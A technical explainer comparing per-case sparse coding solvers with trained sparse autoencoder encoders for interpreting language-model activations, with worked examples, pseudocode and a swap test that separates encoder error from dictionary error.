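# Interpreting AI Models by Optimising Each Case or by Training an Interpreter

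## Solving each case afresh or training a predictor

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies which properties of an input a neural network (the target model) represents, which of them lead to a given output, and how a person might describe them. In per-case optimisation, researchers run an iterative solver or a search separately for each activation or output until it reaches a good answer. Alternatively, they train a second network, called a trained interpreter, on many cases in advance, and it then answers each new case in a single pass. A trained interpreter is much faster to use, but its answers are usually somewhat worse. The practical difficulty is finding out how much worse they are and whether the difference matters for the intended use.

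### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer in the model then updates these lists, using information from the other tokens available to the model. An activation is the list for one token at one layer, and 4,096 numbers is a typical length. A model with 32 layers produces 32,000 activations for a text of 1,000 tokens, and each is a separate thing to interpret.

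Reading the numbers one at a time explains little. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a small language model in which a single neuron (one entry in such a list) responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations rather than its own neuron.

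Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, deliberately produced the effect by training tiny networks to hold five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more of them, at oblique angles. This causes interference, because one active feature looks like weak activity in its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active together and a nonlinear output step can filter out small amounts of noise. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

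Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, ran a small check on a real image model. They added its activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, and the sum approximated its activation for a picture of both. The same held for photographs of a dog and a cat, and for ten further examples. They point out that addition alone cannot represent which features belong together, because the sum of "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" is the same whichever of the two shapes is blue.

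Superposition can be written as y = Wz, where y is the activation, a vector of M numbers, and z holds the strengths of N features, with N much larger than M. Each column of the matrix W, called the dictionary, is the direction for one feature. The vector z is called the sparse code because almost all of its entries are zero, and the directions with non-zero entries form its support. Interpreting y means recovering z. Ordinary algebra cannot do this because there are more unknowns than equations, so infinitely many codes fit the same activation.

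Sparsity makes the problem solvable. According to compressed sensing theory, a nonlinear method can recover a code with K active features, for a suitably random W, once M exceeds some constant times K log(N/K). *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this takes about 920 dimensions for a million features with 100 active at once. A linear read-out, such as a probe (a small classifier, usually linear, trained to detect one property), would need about 20,000. Both figures set the constants to one. In the paper's simulations, recovery began to succeed at around twice the number of dimensions the formula gives. That would be about 1,840 here, which is still fewer than the 4,096 available. So an activation may well contain information that no linear method can fully decode.

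### Two routes to the same code

All of this assumes that the dictionary W is known. Nobody knows the dictionary of a real model, so researchers have to learn it, along with the codes, from a large collection of activations.

Classical sparse coding takes the codes first. With W fixed, it solves this problem for each activation:

minimise over z:  ½‖y − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z, and it pushes most of them to exactly zero. The number λ sets how much error one will accept in exchange for a sparser code. Counting the non-zero entries would express the aim more directly, but that version is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every instance. The L1 version with a fixed dictionary is convex,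 so a solver cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. To learn the dictionary as well, one alternates between solving for the codes of many activations and adjusting W to reduce the error. The columns of W keep a fixed length, since otherwise they could grow while the coefficients shrank, which would lower the penalty without making the code sparser.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns the dictionary together with a function that predicts the codes. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, set it beside the classical method. In the notation used above, its two halves are:

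encoder:  ẑ = ReLU(Ey + b)

decoder:  ŷ = Wẑ + c

E is a matrix of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts all four learned quantities to minimise the same sum of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty, averaged over the collection. (Some later SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries.) After training, computing a code takes one matrix multiplication, one addition and one cut-off. The SAE thus predicts the kind of code that sparse coding finds by solving an optimisation problem for each case.

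*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes a standard solver called ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. Its first step has the same form as an SAE encoder, a linear map followed by a threshold. Starting from a code of all zeros, ISTA multiplies the activation y by the transposed dictionary, which scores every direction by its overlap with y, and then sets the low scores to zero. Unlike the encoder, ISTA continues, and each later step corrects the scores for the overlap between directions, so that one direction's score stops counting what another already explains.

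The later steps matter when directions overlap. Suppose two directions of length one have a dot product of 0.8. An activation equal to twice the first direction scores 2 on the first and 1.6 on the second, even though the second feature is absent. An activation equal to half the second direction scores 0.5 on it. No threshold on the second direction can remove the false 1.6 and keep the true 0.5. The solver avoids this problem by subtracting what the first direction explains. An SAE encoder has learned weights and need not use the plain transpose, so with two directions in a plane it could undo the overlap exactly. No such inverse exists when there are more directions than dimensions, and O'Neill and colleagues proved that, under standard conditions, some loss always remains.

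Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods but chose SAEs, partly for scale, since they wanted to train on 8 billion activations. They also worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the target model itself cannot access. An SAE encoder resembles the model's own layers, so it should have about the same power to separate features. The worry has some force, because a solver can find a feature in y that no later layer uses. But they argued from plausibility and did not measure the effect, and the part of their argument that rests on NP-hardness applies to exact sparsity, not to the L1 problem that many solvers work on. The field has largely made the same choice. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, call SAEs the standard tool for extracting concepts from activations, but note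 that the encoder's single pass may return a suboptimal code.

### Amortisation and its price

Statisticians call the trained approach amortised inference, because the computation spent on training is spread over every later case. The term comes from variational inference, a branch of statistics in which one seeks the best approximate distribution over each data point's hidden causes. In the general form Amos gives, each case y has an objective f(z; y) to minimise over possible answers z, and one trains a function to map y directly to an answer that nearly minimises f.

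A trained predictor can be much faster than solving each case afresh. One example in the tutorial is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses images into a few hidden variables and rebuilds them. Its encoder solves a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds. Amos puts the speedup at a factor of 25,000, not counting the time spent training the encoder.

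What one pays for this is the amortisation gap. If ẑ(y) is the predicted answer, the gap for one case is

gap(y) = f(ẑ(y); y) − min f(z; y)

where the minimum runs over all allowed answers z. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the prediction does as well as the best solution. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, defined it in this way for VAEs, as a difference in the value of the objective. They kept it apart from the approximation gap, the loss that remains after a perfect solve because the allowed answers do not include the true one. An SAE can have a similar trouble in its dictionary: if the directions are wrong, even a perfect solver returns the wrong features.

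The amortisation gap, averaged over the cases of interest, is the shortfall of the best possible encoder of the chosen form plus the further shortfall of the encoder that training actually produced. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) makes the same distinction, but uses "amortization gap" only for the first and calls the second an optimisation gap. The wider sense is more useful for someone choosing a tool because both shortfalls affect the user, though they have different remedies.

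If the encoder is too simple to express the solution, a larger one should help. Cremer and colleagues tested this by retraining their VAEs with larger encoders and measuring the gap on the training images, where failure to generalise plays no part. The gap fell from 4.22 to 3.09 nats (a unit of log-likelihood) on pictures of clothing, and from 1.34 to 1.11 on handwritten digits. The models were small, and the larger encoders only partly closed the gap. *Amortized Variational Inference* (Margossian and Blei, 2023) shows that the gap can close completely for simple hierarchical models, but that for some others, such as hidden Markov models, which describe sequences, it cannot, however large the encoder.

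Training on limited data causes a different kind of error, and a larger encoder can make it worse. Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022), in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, trained a VAE on handwritten digits for so long that its performance on new images deteriorated. They then retrained only the encoder, on the test images themselves, and most of the deterioration disappeared, so the encoder had overfitted far more than the rest of the model. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) recommends sometimes restricting an encoder's capacity. Zhang and colleagues instead trained the encoder on additional images sampled from the VAE. In a compression test on digits, this reduced the compressed size from 0.185 to 0.179 bits per dimension without adding computation at the time of use. The original encoder needed seven added optimisation steps per image to match that figure, which more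 than doubled the compression time.

Their test images came from the same distribution as the training images, but a deployed interpreter may receive inputs from a different one. Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe a case with three features. In training, the first feature appears only with the second, and the second sometimes appears with the third. An encoder can then do well by treating signs of the second feature as evidence for the first, but it fails when the first appears with the third. A solver does not learn this shortcut because it fits each code afresh, although its dictionary still comes from training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues judge success by whether a method recovers the true code, not by the value of the objective, so their results are not on the same scale as those of Cremer and colleagues.

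The ranking of the two methods can even reverse depending on how their solutions are judged. A solver minimises the objective it is given, but that minimum may differ from the truth. Amos reports a case from protein modelling in which Sercu and colleagues (2021) found that a trained predictor gave better solutions than the classical per-protein fit. They attributed this to the small amount of data for each protein, which the predictor could supplement with what it had learned from other proteins.

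### The same choice in three tasks

Amortisation also applies beyond sparse codes. The same choice between solving each case afresh and training a predictor arises in attribution, which scores how much an input or an internal component contributed to one output, and in describing an activation in words.

| Task | Mark of a good answer | Per-case method | Trained method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decompose an activation into features | A few directions rebuild the activation | Iterative sparse solver with a fixed dictionary | SAE encoder |
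| Attribute an output to its causes | Scores match the effect of changing each part | Repeated runs of the target model with parts changed or removed | Explainer network that predicts the scores |
| Describe an activation in words | The text carries enough to rebuild the activation | Search over candidate descriptions | Verbaliser, a language model trained to write the description |

The choice between the last two columns depends on four things: how accurate the answer is, compared with both the best solution and what the target model actually does; how easily someone can check it; how much compute the method takes in total, including training; and how soon each answer arrives. A sparse code's reconstruction is easy to test, whichever method produced the code, because one can multiply the code by W and compare the result with y. A sentence can't be tested this way. Total compute and speed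 are separate concerns, since an audit of stored conversations can wait a week for a method that uses little compute, but a monitor that has to stop a reply before the user sees it cannot.

Many systems mix the two approaches. Amos calls a predictor fully amortised if it never uses the objective after training, and semi-amortised if it still does, usually over several steps. O'Neill and colleagues describe a mixture for SAEs called inference-time optimisation, which keeps the trained dictionary, discards the encoder, and solves for the code of each new activation. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also keep the encoder and start the solver from its prediction instead of from zero. LISTA, an older design that Gregor and LeCun introduced in 2010, builds the solver into the predictor. *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (2026) describes LISTA as unfolding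 the iterations of ISTA into the layers of a network and learning the weights from data, so the designer fixes the number of steps in advance.

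## Finding the sparse code of one activation

Given a trained dictionary W, several well-studied solvers can find the code of a single activation. The most common are matching pursuit, orthogonal matching pursuit, gradient pursuit, ISTA and its faster variant, FISTA. They all repeatedly score every direction by its dot product with the residual, which is the part of the activation that the current code does not reconstruct, but they use the scores differently.

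Before solving, we must subtract the decoder's learned offset c from the activation, because the directions account only for what remains. In the formulas below, we also assume that every direction has length one.

In a small example, the dictionary has three directions in a plane, w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and w₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is y = (2.2, 1.6), which is 1 times w₁ plus 2 times w₃. The scores of the three directions are 2.2, 1.6 and 2.6. A tied encoder, which computes its scores with the dictionary's own directions, would return 2.2 for w₁ and 2.6 for w₃ if it kept the top two. It finds the right support, but both coefficients are too large because the dot product of w₁ and w₃ is 0.6, so each score also contains 0.6 times the other feature's coefficient. The rebuilt activation is (3.76, 2.08) instead of (2.2, 1.6).

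### Greedy solvers

Matching pursuit avoids some of this double counting by choosing one direction at a time and subtracting its contribution before it scores the rest.

```
matching_pursuit(y, W, k):
    z = 0;  r = y
    repeat k times:
        j = index with the largest |w_j · r|
        a = w_j · r
        z_j = z_j + a
        r = r − a w_j
    return z
```

In the example, the first step picks w₃ with coefficient 2.6 and leaves the residual (0.64, −0.48). The second step picks w₁ with coefficient 0.64 and leaves (0, −0.48), so the code is now 0.64 on w₁ and 2.6 on w₃. The squared error has fallen from 7.40 to 0.64 and then to 0.23. It cannot rise, because each step reduces it by a². *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) restates this property and Mallat and Zhang's 1993 proof that the procedure converges.

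The coefficient of w₃ is still 2.6 instead of 2, because matching pursuit does not go back to correct earlier choices. A third step would pick w₂ with a coefficient of −0.48. The reconstruction would then be perfect, but the code would include a feature that is absent from the activation. Codes from most SAEs contain no negative numbers. A solver produces comparable codes if it picks the largest signed score instead of the largest absolute one and stops when no score is positive.

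The matching pursuit pseudocode in a widely used progress update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team (Conmy, Nanda and colleagues, 2024) has two slips. It reads each coefficient from the list of absolute scores, which loses the sign, and it overwrites the earlier coefficient if a direction is chosen again. The version above keeps the sign and adds the new coefficient to the earlier one.

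Orthogonal matching pursuit chooses directions in the same way but refits all the chosen coefficients in every round.

```
orthogonal_matching_pursuit(y, W, k):
    S = {};  r = y
    repeat k times:
        j = index outside S with the largest |w_j · r|
        add j to S
        z_S = least-squares fit of y on the directions in S
        r = y − W_S z_S
    return z
```

Its first step in the example also picks w₃, with a coefficient of 2.6. The second step adds w₁, and the least-squares fit then finds the combination of the two that is closest to y, which has coefficients of exactly 1 and 2.

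Efficient implementations of the refit exist for ordinary processors, but Conmy, Nanda and colleagues found the refit awkward on the graphics chips that run language models. They recommend gradient pursuit, which replaces the exact refit with one gradient step on the chosen coefficients. The gradient requires no extra computation because its entries are the scores the solver has already computed.

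```
gradient_pursuit(y, W, k):            (non-negative version)
    z = 0
    repeat k times:
        r = y − W z
        s = Wᵀ r
        S = {indices where z is not 0} plus {index of the largest s}
        g = s on S, and 0 elsewhere
        d = W g
        z = max(z + (d · r / d · d) g, 0)
    return z
```

The fraction (d · r) / (d · d) is the step length that reduces the error most. After two steps in the example, gradient pursuit has the same answer as matching pursuit, 0.64 and 2.6. If we then freeze the support and update only the coefficients, the coefficient of w₁ rises to 0.87 and that of w₃ drops to 2.22, and the two approach 1 and 2. A few of these extra steps get close to the result of orthogonal matching pursuit with little compute.

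### Solvers with a penalty

ISTA solves the L1 problem from the previous section by adjusting all N coefficients in every step, rather than choosing directions one by one. Each step moves the code down the gradient of the reconstruction error and then applies a soft threshold, which pulls every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount and sets any smaller than that amount to exactly zero. FISTA takes the same step but starts from a point slightly beyond the current code, in the direction of its last movement.

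```
FISTA(y, W, λ, start):
    L = largest eigenvalue of WᵀW
    z = u = start;  t = 1
    repeat until z stops changing:
        v = u + Wᵀ(y − W u) / L             (gradient step)
        z_new = sign(v) max(|v| − λ/L, 0)   (soft threshold)
        t_new = (1 + √(1 + 4t²)) / 2
        u = z_new + ((t − 1) / t_new)(z_new − z)
        z = z_new;  t = t_new
    return z
```

Setting u = z_new in the second-to-last update removes the momentum and gives plain ISTA. Momentum improves the guaranteed rate of convergence. After n steps, the objective exceeds its minimum by at most an amount proportional to 1/n with ISTA, and to 1/n² with FISTA. L depends only on the dictionary, so it needs to be computed only once.

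With λ = 0.16, ISTA converges in the example to coefficients of 0.9 on w₁ and 1.9 on w₃. The support is right, but both coefficients are 0.1 too small because the penalty grows with their size as well as their number. A final least-squares fit on the support removes this shrinkage. Starting from zero, the first step makes all three coefficients nonzero, and the coefficient of w₂ returns to zero only at the 40th step. Stopping after ten steps would leave w₂ in the code, although it is absent from both the activation and the converged solution.

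### What to set and what it costs

| Solver | The user sets | Main work per step |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit | Number of features k, or an error at which to stop | Scoring all N directions: MN multiplications |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | The same | The same, plus a least-squares fit on the chosen directions |
| Gradient pursuit | The same | The same, plus two products with the chosen directions |
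| ISTA, FISTA | Penalty λ, a tolerance or number of steps, a starting code | Scoring all directions, plus up to MN multiplications to rebuild the activation |

Scoring every direction once takes as many multiplications as one pass through an SAE encoder. With activations of M = 4,096 numbers and a dictionary of N = 65,536 directions, that is about 268 million, so a greedy solver that looks for 100 features does about as much computation as 100 encoder passes. Storing the dot products between all pairs of directions lets matching pursuit update its scores with N subtractions per step, but the table would have 4.3 billion entries for this dictionary. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, instead allows each direction only d non-zero entries, which reduces the multiplications per scoring from MN to dN but makes the dictionary somewhat less faithful.

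Choosing k is hard because nobody knows how many features are active in a real activation, and the number surely varies from token to token. A stopping rule based on the error adapts to this variation. *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (Chanin, 2025) stops the solver when the error falls below a threshold or the same direction is picked repeatedly, and caps the number of steps to limit the worst-case running time. The penalty λ has a less direct meaning than k or an error threshold, but its useful values have an upper limit. Once λ reaches the highest score that any direction has on y itself (2.6 in the example), the solver returns a code of all zeros. One can start there and lower λ until the codes have a reasonable size.

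The greedy solvers start from an empty code. ISTA and FISTA can start from any code, and because the L1 problem is convex, they reach the same objective value from every start if run to convergence. The starting code matters when they run for only a few steps. Starting from the SAE encoder's output, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues did in some runs, may then save many steps.

### When the code is unique

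A solver that reaches zero error may still return the wrong features. Suppose y = (1, 1), the sum of w₁ and w₂. The scores of w₁, w₂ and w₃ are 1, 1 and 1.4, so orthogonal matching pursuit picks w₃ first, although it isn't part of the true code. It then adds w₁, refits, and returns 0.25 on w₁ and 1.25 on w₃. This rebuilds y exactly with two features, as many as the true code has, so the user can't detect the mistake from the error or the sparsity.

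The L1 solver makes the same mistake, so greedy selection alone does not explain it. The coefficients add up to 1.5 in the wrong code and 2 in the true code, so the L1 penalty is lower for the wrong one. With λ = 0.16, ISTA converges to 0.15 on w₁ and 1.15 on w₃.

The problem is that this dictionary allows more than one code for the same activation. Since 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂ − w₃ = 0, adding any multiple of (0.6, 0.8, −1) to a code leaves the activation unchanged. Subtracting 1.25 times this vector turns the true code (1, 1, 0) into the false one (0.25, 0, 1.25). The activation in the first example, (2.2, 1.6), also has a second code, since it equals 2.2w₁ + 1.6w₂. Orthogonal matching pursuit found the true code there only because it happened to be the kind that the solver tends to return.

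Two codes with at most k non-zero entries each differ by a vector with at most 2k non-zero entries. If both codes give the same activation, W maps that difference to zero. So every code with at most k active features is unique exactly when any 2k directions of the dictionary are linearly independent. In a plane, at most two directions can be linearly independent, so uniqueness can be guaranteed only for codes with one active feature.

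Independence is enough only if there is no noise. When 2k directions are independent but nearly cancel, two very different codes give almost the same activation, and a small error decides between them. The restricted isometry property rules this out. It holds at order s with constant δ if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Wz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most s non-zero entries, so that W roughly preserves the length of sparse vectors. At order 2k, any δ below 1 makes the code unique. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, cites a stronger result by Candès: if δ at order 2k is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, L1 minimisation finds the code, and small amounts of noise cause only small errors. In the example δ is already 0.8 at order 2, because of the overlap between w₂ and w₃, and at order 3 the property fails altogether.

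Random directions satisfy this property with high probability if there are enough dimensions, but the directions of a trained dictionary are not random, and testing the property for a given dictionary is NP-hard. A faster test uses the cumulative coherence μ(r), which is the largest sum of absolute dot products between any one direction and r others. A classical theorem guarantees that orthogonal matching pursuit finds every code with k features if μ(k) + μ(k − 1) is below 1. Computing μ only requires sorting each direction's absolute dot products with the rest and adding up the largest ones.

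The test is so strict that almost any real dictionary will fail it. To pass with 50 active features, the largest overlaps of the worst-placed direction would have to average about 0.01, but two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.016. The solver's codes can still be right when a dictionary fails, because the theorem covers the worst combination of features and most activations are easier. Mendoza-Smith proves conditions of this kind for the dictionaries in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* and uses them to motivate the design, but does not claim that the trained dictionaries meet them.

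It is more useful to test the answer for one activation at a time, by removing a chosen direction from the dictionary and solving again. If the error stays as low with no more features than before, the activation does not determine whether that feature is present. Removing w₃ in the second example gives the code (1, 1), again with zero error. The test requires one extra solve for each chosen feature, so it suits a few important activations but not a whole corpus.

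### Why a single pass falls short

In the second example, no method could have identified the true code. But O'Neill and colleagues proved that an SAE encoder cannot recover the correct code for some activations, even when that code is unique and a solver can find it.

The theorem assumes N features, of which any K may be active together, with K at least 2. The dictionary has the restricted isometry property and projects the features to M dimensions, where M is smaller than N but at least K log(N/K). The encoder applies one linear map, then a nonlinear function such as ReLU to each entry of the result. Under these conditions, no such encoder recovers every code exactly.

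This is because everything the encoder computes before the nonlinear step has passed through M dimensions. Let P = EW, where E is the encoder's matrix. The entry Pᵢⱼ is the signal that feature j, active alone at strength 1, produces in the encoder's slot for feature i. Suppose the encoder were perfect. We can ignore the bias, which cannot help because the output has to be right at every strength.

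1. When only feature j is active, slot j must show 1, so Pⱼⱼ = 1. Every other slot must show 0 after the ReLU, so Pᵢⱼ is zero or negative.
2. When i and j are both active at strength 1, slot i receives Pᵢᵢ + Pᵢⱼ = 1 + Pᵢⱼ, because the map is linear. It must show 1, so Pᵢⱼ = 0.
3. This holds for every pair, so P is the N × N identity matrix, which has rank N. But P is a product of two matrices that meet in M dimensions, so its rank is at most M. Since M is smaller than N, this is a contradiction.

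The theorem assumes K is at least 2 because the second step needs two features to be active at once. When only one feature is active, negative interference is harmless because the ReLU removes it.

The theorem's standard is exact recovery of every possible code, and it doesn't establish how large the errors are or how often they occur. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the theorem is compatible with earlier proofs that shallow autoencoders recover most codes approximately, if the codes are random and the weights start near the true dictionary.

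Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how many dimensions a linear read-out needs if each coefficient may be off by a small amount ε. The read-out for one feature picks up interference from each of the k active ones. In the worst case, all the interference has the same sign and adds up, so each overlap must stay below about ε/k. Keeping overlaps that small requires a number of dimensions that grows with k². They proved a lower bound of order (k²/log k) log(N/k), which holds even if the read-out directions differ from the dictionary's. For a solver, on the order of k log(N/k) dimensions is enough.

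With the constants set to one, these two formulas give the earlier figures of about 20,000 dimensions for a linear read-out and 920 for a solver, for a million features with 100 active. Garg and colleagues also showed that adding a bias and an activation function to the read-out barely changes the bound, so nearly the same bound applies to an ordinary SAE encoder.

The larger figure describes the worst combination of features. For a typical one, interference from different features partly cancels, and Vompa proved that the required number of dimensions then grows with k log N. This looks close to the solver's k log(N/k), but the constants matter. Vompa's formula, for noise-free activations, is

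d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2N/p)

where d is the number of dimensions and p the accepted chance of failure. To tell features of strength 1 from absent ones, ε has to be about 0.5. With p at 1%, a million features and 100 active, the formula gives about 15,300 dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions it guarantees success for about 26 active features. This is a sufficient number and not a strict limit, although Vompa's simulations with random directions came close to it when failures were rare. Related features in a real model probably have similar directions and occur together, so their interference would cancel less.

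A different argument reaches the same conclusion without requiring exact recovery. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) assume that features switch on and off independently and that the activation contains noise. The best output an encoder can then give is the probability that each feature is on. They prove that when a feature's direction partly overlaps another's, no function of a single linear score equals this probability.

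They illustrate the reason with a wet lawn, which either rain or a sprinkler could explain. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely, and because rain would explain the lawn, the sprinkler becomes less likely, even though the roof is no direct evidence about the sprinkler. Statisticians call this explaining away. How much one piece of evidence should count depends on the others, and a fixed set of weights cannot express that. The result covers ReLU encoders and several newer designs, but not TopK encoders, which keep only the k features with the highest scores. Selecting features this way is of limited help, because the scores contain the interference. In the second example above, the direction w₃ has the highest score even though it is absent.

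### Encoders that iterate

Every argument in the last few paragraphs concerns a single linear map. An encoder with several rounds escapes them, and LISTA, the unrolled version of ISTA, was the first of this kind. One can write a step of ISTA as

z ← soft(Ay + Bz, θ)

where soft is the soft threshold, A = Wᵀ/L, B = I − WᵀW/L and θ = λ/L. The matrix B does the explaining away: its off-diagonal entries subtract from each coefficient what the other active directions already account for. LISTA keeps this form but learns A, B and θ, so that a few layers can do the work of many ISTA steps. The rank argument no longer applies, because B acts on a code of N numbers that has already been through a nonlinear step.

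The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) points out that an SAE encoder is a one-layer LISTA network. The training differs, because the original LISTA takes the dictionary as given and learns to reproduce sparse codes that a solver has already computed. A LISTA network with more than one layer also needs the matrix B, which has N² entries, or 4.3 billion weights for 65,536 directions.

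Vompa's IHT-SAE avoids these drawbacks. It starts from the code of a TopK encoder. In each of a fixed number of rounds, it computes the residual with the SAE's own decoder, corrects all the coefficients by a learned step and keeps only the k largest. Apart from the learned steps, this is a classical solver called iterative hard thresholding. IHT-SAE has no separate matrix B, and its dictionary is trained along with the other parameters.

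The matching-pursuit SAE goes further towards the per-case approach. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) replaces the learned encoder with matching pursuit. The network runs a fixed number of pursuit steps on each activation and rebuilds the activation from the chosen directions. Training adjusts the dictionary to reduce the error, so the dictionary comes to suit the solver that will use it. Chanin describes the result as a TopK SAE with a tied encoder that picks its features one at a time instead of all at once. Nothing predicts the code in advance, so each new activation requires a full search.

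Costa and colleagues designed the matching-pursuit SAE for features that form hierarchies. They tested it on synthetic data with 20 known concepts, made up of 11 parents and nine children. Three of the parents had three children each. Two standard SAEs merged the directions of children with those of their parents. A Matryoshka SAE, a type meant to capture hierarchy, kept parents and children separate but distorted the relations between siblings. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered both kinds of structure as long as siblings overlapped only moderately, but it also lost accuracy when they overlapped strongly.

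On four image models, including CLIP and DINOv2, matching pursuit explained more of the variance than standard SAEs with the same number of active features. It also let users change that number after training. More steps always lowered the error, while a TopK SAE trained for one value of k often got worse at another. On CLIP, which represents both pictures and captions, standard SAEs mostly learned features that responded to only one of the two, while many of the matching-pursuit features responded to both.

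The synthetic test is the best evidence here that the method finds the right features, because it is the only test with known answers. Better reconstruction on image models does not establish this, as the code for (1, 1) showed. Another reason for caution is that directions in the matching-pursuit dictionaries overlapped more than those in standard SAEs, and overlap makes codes ambiguous. But the directions the solver chose together for a given activation overlapped less. Costa and colleagues do not present their design as a generally better SAE, and they expect it to do worse where features have no hierarchy.

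The best kind of iteration seems to depend on how the coefficients are distributed. On CLIP's image activations, Vompa found that a single-pass TopK encoder explained 70% of the variance, 16 rounds of the IHT-SAE explained 75.8%, and 32 steps of matching pursuit, which take as much computation as the 16 rounds, explained 76.2%. On a language model, only matching pursuit clearly improved on the single pass. Vompa's explanation is that a few coefficients in language models are far larger than the rest, and matching pursuit removes these first, so they no longer distort the scores of the small ones.

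## Testing whether the encoder or the dictionary causes the error

A sparse code can be wrong because the encoder picks the wrong directions from a good dictionary, or because the dictionary doesn't contain the right directions. A solver or a better encoder can correct the first problem, but correcting the second requires training a new dictionary. It therefore helps to know which problem one has before spending compute on a solver.

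The swap test answers this by keeping the dictionary fixed and replacing only the encoder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran it in full, with up to four codes for each held-out activation:

```
swap_test(y, SAE, W_true if known):
    z_enc  = SAE encoder applied to y
    z_cold = solver(y − c, W, start = 0)
    z_warm = solver(y − c, W, start = z_enc)
    z_true = solver(y, W_true, start = 0)
```

W and c are the SAE's own dictionary and offset. With an L1 penalty, a difference between the objective values reached from the cold and warm starts means that the solver has not run for long enough. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that 100 FISTA steps were enough to make them agree. With ten steps or fewer, the warm start helped somewhat for TopK SAEs and hardly at all for other types. Greedy solvers can only be run from a cold start.

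The codes being compared should have about the same number of active features, because more active features nearly always lower the error. The penalty λ also needs tuning for the solver, since the value from SAE training may not suit it. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used 0.1 in the solver and 0.0001 in SAE training, then repeated the test with values from 0.001 to 2 to check that this mismatch did not explain their result.

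### Measuring the result

On a real model, one can measure the reconstruction error or the loss recovered, which is how much of the target model's performance survives when the reconstruction replaces the activation:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

A value of 1 means the model predicts text as well as before, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than a vector of zeros.

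Neither measure establishes that the code is right. On synthetic data, where the true codes are known, researchers check the learned codes with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). They pair each learned feature with one true feature, correlate the two sets of coefficients over many activations, and average the results. An MCC of 1 means the codes match the truth up to scale. A low MCC can come from either the encoder or the dictionary, so two narrower measures help locate the fault. The cosine similarity between paired directions depends only on the dictionary. The precision of the support, the share of chosen features that are truly active, shows how well the encoder selects features.

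A solver can reconstruct an activation more accurately than the encoder but recover a feature's strength less accurately. Suppose the true directions of features A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE has learned B correctly but has (0.8, 0.6) for A. If both features are active at strength 1, the activation is (1, 1). A tied encoder returns 1.4 for A and 1 for B, with a squared error of 0.72. A solver without a penalty returns 1.25 and 0.25, which reduces the error to zero. But the encoder had B's strength exactly right, and the solver gives B a quarter of that strength because it uses B's coefficient to compensate for the error in A's direction.

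| Result of the swap | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The solver recovers the true code much better than the encoder | The encoder | Use the solver or train a stronger encoder |
| The solver lowers the error but recovers the true code no better | The dictionary | Retrain the dictionary |
| The solver improves neither, but does well with the true dictionary | The dictionary, or a poor λ | Try other values of λ, then retrain |
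| The cold and warm starts end with different objective values | Too few solver steps | Run the solver for longer |
| The solver fails even with the true dictionary | A poor λ, or too many active features for the number of dimensions | Try other values of λ; if none works, a better dictionary will not help |

### Gains in reconstruction on a fixed dictionary

Lewis Smith ran an early swap test for the 2024 progress update from Conmy and Nanda's team at Google DeepMind. Smith kept the dictionaries of several SAEs, trained on a one-layer language model with different sparsity penalties, but replaced the encoders with a solver called gradient pursuit. With the same number of active features, the solver generally recovered clearly more of the loss than the original encoders. It did very badly with a random dictionary of the same size, so the gain depended on the learned directions, not just on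 the solver's flexibility.

Using the same solver for every dictionary also let Smith compare the dictionaries. The best one came from an SAE with about 99 active features per activation. It worked better than the dictionaries of sparser SAEs even when the solver was allowed far fewer than 99 features. Smith found similar results at other places in the network and in larger models, and suggested training SAEs with more active features than one finally wants, then reducing the number.

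*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) offers a likely explanation. In its toy models, an SAE with too few active features mixes correlated features into each other's directions, because a single coefficient on a blended direction can partly reconstruct both features. This happens even when the true directions are at right angles. Training an SAE for very sparse codes may therefore produce a worse dictionary, which a solver cannot correct later.

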